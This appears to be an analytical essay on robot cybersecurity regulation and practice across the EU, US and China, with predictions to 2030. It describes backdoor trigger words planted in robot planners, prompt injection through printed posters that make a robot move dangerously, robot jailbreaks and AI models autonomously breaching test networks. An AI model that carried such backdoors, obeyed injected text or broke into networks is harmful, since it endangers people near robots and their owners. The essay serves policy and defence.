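The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that describes attacks on a model in any detail. Under *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, providers of high-risk AI must, where appropriate, take measures against tampering with training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The first two would cover the hidden trigger words that the Binghamton researchers planted in robot planners. The third could cover a malicious poster, although the article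 does not mention prompt injection by name.

Robot makers will not have to follow Article 15 directly. An amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, removed most of the Act's direct requirements for machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

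EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them. Makers would no longer need separate assessments of the AI part and the whole machine. EUROGIP adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

Whether the amended Act's requirements apply also depends on which models count as high-risk. The Act treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only for convenience, automation or better performance. A model that decides where a robot pours hot water therefore seems to be a safety component. However, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs an independent safety assessment. A robot with a conventional safety controller may not need one, so the requirements could exclude the model that moves its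 arms. They would then not address the harms a safety controller is worst at preventing, such as the robot throwing away someone's medicine.

Even where Article 15 applies, it sets no measurable level of protection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and in the Act's provisions for general-purpose AI models, and is intended to inform future standards. The Act separately requires suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against theft and tampering. If a robot is built on such a model, these duties fall on the model's supplier, not on the robot company that adapts it.

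Under certain conditions, the amendment also lets a high-risk system satisfy Article 15's security requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an assessor used to checking passwords and updates may give little attention to adversarial images.

### Standards for arms, humanoids and AI

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but they tell engineers what to do in more detail than laws do. Since its 2025 edition, ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has required engineers to consider whether an attack could make a robot unsafe and, if so, to protect against it. The standard covers security only where it affects safety, so the theft of a factory's production data is outside its scope. It also does not explain how to defend a foundation model.

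Cutting the power can make a humanoid fall, so in 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Such robots may need a controlled way to sit or lie down in an emergency. For security, the group would also have to consider an attacker who triggers this procedure while someone is standing beside the robot.

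ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in safety functions and discusses adversarial inputs. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that can meet existing functional safety standards, those that can meet them only with additional measures, and those with no known way to meet them. A large vision-language-action model would probably fall into the last class. Like IEC TR 63069, the document is only guidance, so a maker can't be certified against it.

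| Standard or report | Deals with attackers? | Deals with attacks on the AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Yes, if an attack could affect safety | No specific requirements |
| ISO 25785-1 (in draft in 2025) | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Yes, as guidance | Yes, as guidance |

### Who could recall a robot in the United States?

The rules depend on where people use the robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall of a household robot if a defect creates a substantial risk of injury. The FDA is responsible for surgical robots and other medical devices, which may also have to comply with section 524B. NHTSA is responsible for vehicles on public roads. No federal agency has a general power to recall a factory or warehouse robot, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can penalise the employer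 who uses it. After the robot at Ajin USA killed a worker in 2016, OSHA proposed about $2.5 million in penalties against the plant and two staffing agencies, but none against the robot's maker.

A security flaw alone might justify recalling a household robot. Under the law, a recall depends on how severe the risk is and how many products have the defect, and does not require an injury. In 2018 the Commission asked for comments on the hazards of connected products and listed malicious software changes as one way a safe product could become dangerous. It excluded privacy and data security from the request. The case for a recall would therefore be stronger if an attacker could reverse an exoskeleton's motors than if they could watch through a vacuum cleaner's camera.

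A maker could still argue, as Fiat Chrysler did, that a vulnerability is not a defect. NHTSA rejected that argument for the Jeep, but under a different law. Until the Commission or a court decides such a case, a robot company cannot be sure whether the argument would succeed.

Since January 2020, California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. If people can log in from outside the local network, each device needs its own password or must make the user create one. The law was meant to prevent mistakes like giving every Hookii mower the same login details. It does not require a threat analysis, and only public prosecutors can enforce it. Britain has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products since April 2024.

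### Security or country of origin?

Proposals in Congress have focused on where robots come from. The American Security Robotics Act, a 2026 bill, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies from China and certain other countries. A similar ban on federal purchases of Chinese drones became law in December 2023. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. The investigation could lead to tariffs.

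These measures would not require any maker to fix a flaw. A federal agency could lose access to a well-protected Chinese robot and still buy an American one with a factory password. A private buyer could still import either. Judging robots by their security would avoid this problem, but authentication and signed updates do not protect an owner against the company that signs the updates, or against a government that can give that company orders. Country of origin is a relevant but crude measure of that risk.

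The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is mainly a security measure, because it sets the same requirements for makers in Hangzhou and Munich. But it also lets authorities consider "non-technical risk factors", which can include a foreign government's influence over a supplier.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. This requirement goes further than the EU's reporting duty, and appears to cover flaws that foreign researchers report to Unitree. China also generally forbids people to publish a vulnerability before a fix exists, or to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. The limit on publishing gives owners some protection against attackers who learn from publications, but weakens the kind of public pressure that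 helped get the Jeep repaired. Critics outside China fear that Chinese intelligence services could use the reports before makers have repaired their products.

China is also writing standards for humanoids. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for these standards that includes a part on safety and ethics. The framework lists the standards the committee wants, but does not itself require makers to defend a robot or its model against attack.

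## What does the record predict for robotics firms?

On paper, robots are about where cars, plants and medical devices were at the same stage, but in practice they are behind. The table counts years from the first public proof in each field that an attacker could do physical harm. For robots, that proof was the 2015 work on the Raven II surgical robot.

| Years from first public proof to | Cars | Plants and power grids | Medical devices | Robots |
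|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recall or similar action | 5 | None found | 7 | None found after 11 |
| First guidance | 6 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| First full standard | 11 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| First binding law | 12 | 7 | 15 | 12 |

The robot guidance is a 2018 ISO report advising machine makers on IT security. The standard is the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers only industrial robots. The law is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which starts to apply in January 2027. Each robot figure would be two years lower if counted instead from 2017, when *Breaking the Laws of Robotics* showed the danger for factory arms. The rules came fairly early because committees and lawmakers could reuse work done for other products.

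Robots have improved much less. In 2017 IOActive recommended encryption, authentication, secure default settings and a channel for reporting flaws. Nine years later, it found that none of the three consumer robots it helped test had any of these.

Robots driven by foundation models are at an earlier stage. If the RoboPAIR attacks of 2024 are the starting point, these robots are about where cars were in 2012. The EU's AI requirements for machinery, due by August 2028, would come only four years after those attacks, if the requirements cover such robots at all.

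On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices with radios before sale, stopped approving new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". The FCC (2026) fact sheet defines these as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds. FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a government finding that hostile actors could use data from such robots "to remotely commandeer" them. China has roughly 85% of the humanoid market, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026), so the ban affects most of the industry.

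The ban is not a recall, because it exempts robots that people already own and models the FCC has already approved (Quartz, 2026). It also depends on where a company builds its robots, so a maker could avoid it by moving its factory to the United States without fixing any flaws. A maker can also apply to the Department of War for an exemption.

The record supports six predictions for the years to about 2030.

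### Most makers will wait until someone hacks their own product

Security costs a robot maker money, and customers can't see it in a product demonstration. But they notice when someone hacks a product they have heard of. Fiat Chrysler recalled the Jeep within days of the magazine article, and Unitree opened its disclosure programme after researchers published a way to take over its robots.

General warnings seem to have less effect. In 2020 CISA's *Robot Motion Servers* alerted industry to a flaw in programs that pass movement targets to industrial robots, which could let an attacker on a neighbouring network run code on the controller. The flaw affected robots from many manufacturers, so the alert probably put little pressure on any one company.

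This prediction could fail because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require robot makers to have a disclosure policy and secure default settings from December 2027, whether or not anyone has hacked their robots. Some companies may also learn from attacks on their competitors' robots. AgiBot published a disclosure policy in September 2026, although the best-known attacks were on Unitree's robots.

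To test the prediction, someone could examine the twenty largest robot makers just before the Act's main duties begin. The prediction is wrong if most of them already have a working channel for reporting vulnerabilities, signed updates and separate credentials for each robot, and introduced all three before anyone published an exploit for their products. The test needs to check which came first because AI tools may soon make it hard to find a maker whose robots nobody has hacked.

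### Wireless and cloud flaws will get fixed before model flaws

An engineer who adds a missing login can check that it works, but no similar check can prove that a model will ignore every misleading poster. Makers can also repair a server for all their customers at once, as Shark and Unitree did in July 2026.

A contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in August weakly supports this prediction. According to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026), 16 teams recorded 25 successful attacks on simulated robots. The teams solved nearly every challenge involving AI or robot software, and the only one left unsolved involved cryptography and firmware. But VicOne designed the challenges for a contest, so they don't measure how hard it is to attack commercial robots.

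Large model suppliers could reverse this order, because they have the staff to work on model flaws and can replace a model on their own servers overnight. The new database of robot flaws lists confirmed fixes for a larger share of flaws in AI software than in robots, but most of those fixes were probably for ordinary bugs in the programs around the models, since no comparable register exists for weaknesses in the models themselves.

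The prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2028, independent testers find that the strongest known attack on most robots' AI models succeeds less than once in 100 attempts, while robots with shared keys or open Bluetooth functions are still widely sold.

### Buyers and general product law will press harder than robot law

In cars and medical devices, the strongest pressure came from rules written for those industries. For robots, it will probably come from general laws, because robots have no regulator of their own and the general laws already have start dates. Even the FCC's ban, which singles out robots, relies on a law about communications equipment.

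Large buyers can act sooner than lawmakers. A carmaker that wants humanoids on its production line has its own security department and can put conditions in the contract, as carmakers already do when they require suppliers to follow ISO/SAE 21434. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, advises buyers to ask what data a robot collects, where it goes and how updates work, and to check for built-in keys. It cites research in which Unitree's G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator's knowledge.

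Households can't bargain like this, because someone buying a window-cleaning robot can't inspect its cryptographic keys and will mostly compare prices. Pressure on makers of home robots therefore has to come from the law. A serious accident could prompt a government to create a robot regulator. The prediction will be wrong if, by 2030, robot-specific rules have made companies withdraw or redesign more models over security than general laws and customers' contracts have.

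### Companies with roots in the car industry will move first

A carmaker that sells in the EU already employs people who can carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), issue software fixes and agree with suppliers on who does which security work, and its robot division could borrow them. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, and Recorded Future expects other carmakers to apply their mass-production experience to robots. SAE J3061, the car security guidebook, is a precedent for such borrowing because it took its structure from an existing safety standard.

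But carmakers are also good at making parts cheaper, and Recorded Future expects attention to security to fall as production costs fall. A carmaker that owns a robot company also doesn't necessarily share engineers with it. Unitree, a specialist robot company, started its disclosure programme under pressure from researchers.

This prediction is less certain than the first three. A fair test would compare companies of similar size at the end of 2028, because large companies can afford more security whoever owns them. If companies whose owners or security chiefs come from the car industry did not introduce signed updates and separate credentials earlier than the others, that background made no visible difference.

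### Model makers and robot makers will leave security to each other

A model supplier can test how its model answers harmful requests, but it doesn't know every gripper, room and safety controller that customers will combine with it. The robot maker knows those things but can't retrain the model from scratch or see how the supplier trained it. Each can reasonably believe the other is better placed to deal with a malicious poster.

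The same thing happened in the Impala, where nearly all the flaws were at points where one company's code met another's. Such a mismatch would be harder to spot with an AI model, because neither company can write down exactly what the model will do.

Robotics does have an advantage here, because a few large suppliers with reputations to protect may provide models to many robot makers. Google DeepMind already tests its models on disguised requests for physical harm and works closely with the companies that build the robots. It could agree with each company on who tests the finished machine.

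If such agreements become normal, outsiders should be able to tell. The prediction is wrong if, by the end of 2028, most makers of robots with bought-in models publicly state who tests the complete robot against prompt injection, who repairs the model and how quickly. It is also wrong if researchers who report model flaws regularly get a fix without being sent from the robot maker to the model supplier or back.

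### Criminals will halt a fleet before anyone uses a robot to injure someone

Recorded Future calls a major incident involving embodied AI almost certain within the next decade. Its examples include a long factory stoppage, an injury caused by a hijacked robot and industrial espionage. The forecast is easy to fulfil because it covers such different events, and the company sells protection against them.

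The record supports a narrower prediction, that criminals may disable robots to extort their owners. Criminals have shut down hospitals for money, but nobody is known to have killed a patient by hacking a pacemaker. A warehouse that depends on robots would lose money every hour they stood still, so its owner might pay to restart them. Researchers at IOActive presented trial ransomware for humanoid robots in 2018. In 2020, a team led by Mayoral-Vilches presented Akerbeltz, which the team calls the first documented ransomware for industrial robots.

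Some attackers don't want money, though. The people who took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners apparently enjoyed frightening strangers, and they might have done worse with a heavier machine. The attackers at the Saudi refinery made preparations that could have led to a disaster, with no obvious profit for themselves. This prediction would be wrong if a confirmed case of someone deliberately injuring a person through a hacked robot came before any confirmed case of criminals halting a fleet for ransom by attacking the robots or their control service.

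### Faster repairs and faster attackers

Robot makers have advantages that GM lacked in 2010. Most new robots can receive software remotely, so makers can deliver repairs without mailing USB drives. Makers also have standards to follow. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* lists several, including GB/T 45502-2025, a Chinese security baseline for service robots.

Security companies are applying their experience with cars to robots. VicOne, for example, has released a free extension for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. A developer loads a robot and its task, applies an attack such as a manipulated camera image, and watches whether the robot leaves its permitted area or does something else unintended. The developer can repeat the test whenever the model, sensors or software change. The extension helps only with attacks that VicOne or the developer has thought of, but the simulated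 tests can't hurt anyone.

Young companies may still not use these tools. In a VentureBeat article that seems to date from 2021, Gabriel Aguiar Noury of the software company Canonical warned that growing competition would tempt robot makers to ship products quickly without securing them. He added that mechanical and electronics engineers build most robots, and security tools are outside their expertise. The FCC's ban may add to the pressure to ship quickly, because American companies now have a chance to win customers before foreign competitors get exemptions.

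Many published robot flaws still have no confirmed fix. To produce fixes, a maker has to keep paying engineers after the sale. Remote updates don't help if the company has closed or moved its staff to the next model.

Remote updates and AI tools shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but they give a company little reason to look for flaws before anyone complains. Robot makers will therefore probably repair known flaws faster than carmakers did, but keep selling new robots with familiar mistakes.

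Attackers are improving too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test how well AI models can break in. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. No model had completed AISI's test of a small, weakly defended network until April.

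AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network contained no robots, but the result matters for robot makers because they run company networks too. An intruder who gets into the server that sends out updates, or obtains the secret key that makes an update look genuine, may not need to find a flaw in the robots.

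Safeguards offer less protection once similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills. If the same lag applies from December 2026, the abilities shown on Zero Energy would reach open-weight models between April and July 2027, before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. That is a rough guess, because AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps.

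### Can robotics borrow a finished answer?

People who think robotics can adopt security practices from other fields have good evidence. Most published robot flaws are missing logins, shared keys and unprotected updates, which engineers have known how to prevent for decades. Noury urged robot makers to learn from the makers of connected home devices, who shipped products with weak passwords and poor update systems. He also proposed extending existing laws on connected devices to robots instead of writing new ones.

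The objection is that the borrowed methods assume engineers can specify what the system should do, and they can't do that for a household robot that takes any request. VicOne (2026), which sells methods from car security, acknowledges that AI-driven robots no longer rely only on mechanical design and "deterministic control logic". Its chief executive says prompt injection can become "a physical-action problem" when a language model controls a robot.

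The difficulty begins after a TARA has rated the threat, which the method does quite well. Suppose someone has published a text that makes a certain robot swing its arm, and an attacker only has to print the text and hang it where the robot will pass. Like the published Bluetooth exploit for the warehouse robot, this attack takes almost no skill or time, so its feasibility is high. If the arm could also kill someone, the risk value is 5.

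The team will find it harder to show that it has reduced the risk. For the warehouse robot with the open Bluetooth channel, engineers could add authentication and estimate the work needed to defeat it. But if they retrain a model until it ignores the published text, nobody knows whether finding another text that works will take an expert six months or a layman ten minutes. The team then has no sound basis for assigning the points for time and expertise, so it can't say whether the risk value has fallen to 2 or is still 5.

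The disagreement is therefore largely about how far engineers can control a robot's danger from outside the model. Most of the borrowed approach works for an arm that sorts brackets behind a safety controller, but less does for a robot that cooks in someone's home. Methods that start from unsafe actions, such as STPA-Sec, help with the second robot, but engineers still have to recognise each unsafe action in advance and give the robot a way to detect it.

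### Practices that carry over directly

A disclosure channel works the same way for a robot as for a car. The maker needs a public address for reports, a promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules, and someone with the authority to get a flaw fixed.

Signed updates also carry over to robots. The maker uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each update, and the robot checks the signature before installing anything. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Hypershell's exoskeleton relied instead on a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A 16-bit checksum misses random damage only about once in 65,536 cases, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new checksum to match. A maker that uses signatures should keep the secret key on a machine that nobody can reach from the office network, especially given AISI's results.

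Each robot needs its own credentials, so that someone who takes one apart doesn't get the keys to the others. The server must also check what each credential allows. Shark's vacuum cleaners had individual certificates, but as Modern Robotics & A.I. explains, their permissions were far too broad.

Makers should also write down a threat model before they design the robot, because it may reveal that a common defence won't work. Security experts often tell owners to put robots on a separate Wi-Fi network, but that wouldn't isolate the Hookii lawnmower, which has its own mobile phone connection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no documented way for owners to switch that connection off, so only the maker could close that route.

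### Practices that need to change

Threat models for cars mostly list the connections through which commands arrive. For a robot with a vision-language-action model, the list also has to include whatever the cameras and microphones pick up, such as posters, parcel labels, television sound and a visitor's voice. The maker can then decide which actions these inputs may never trigger. For example, the robot could use a label to choose the shelf for a parcel, but never to change its own speed or leave the building.

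Testing has to continue after the robot goes on sale. A carmaker can show that a closed port stays closed, but a new version of a robot's model may be easier to trick than the last one. The robot maker should therefore repeat the strongest known attacks on the complete robot after every change to the model, and publish the worst result as well as the average. It should also keep the previous version ready in case the new one does worse.

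Robots' logs also need more detail. A log showing that the robot received a valid command is of little use if the robot's own model issued the command. Investigators would also need to know which version of the model was running, and to see the instruction it was given and the camera images from the moments before the accident. Images from inside a home are private, so the maker might keep only the last few minutes, encrypted, on the robot and save them permanently only after a collision or an emergency stop.

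Makers and owners also need a plan for flaws that nobody can fix quickly. Recorded Future advises companies to work out in advance how they would take all their robots out of service and what the stoppage would cost. As a less drastic option, a maker can prepare a restricted mode in which the robot handles only known objects in known places until engineers find a better solution. A warehouse might keep most of its work going in this mode, but a hospital that relies on robots to lift patients would still need enough nurses and hoists to manage without them.
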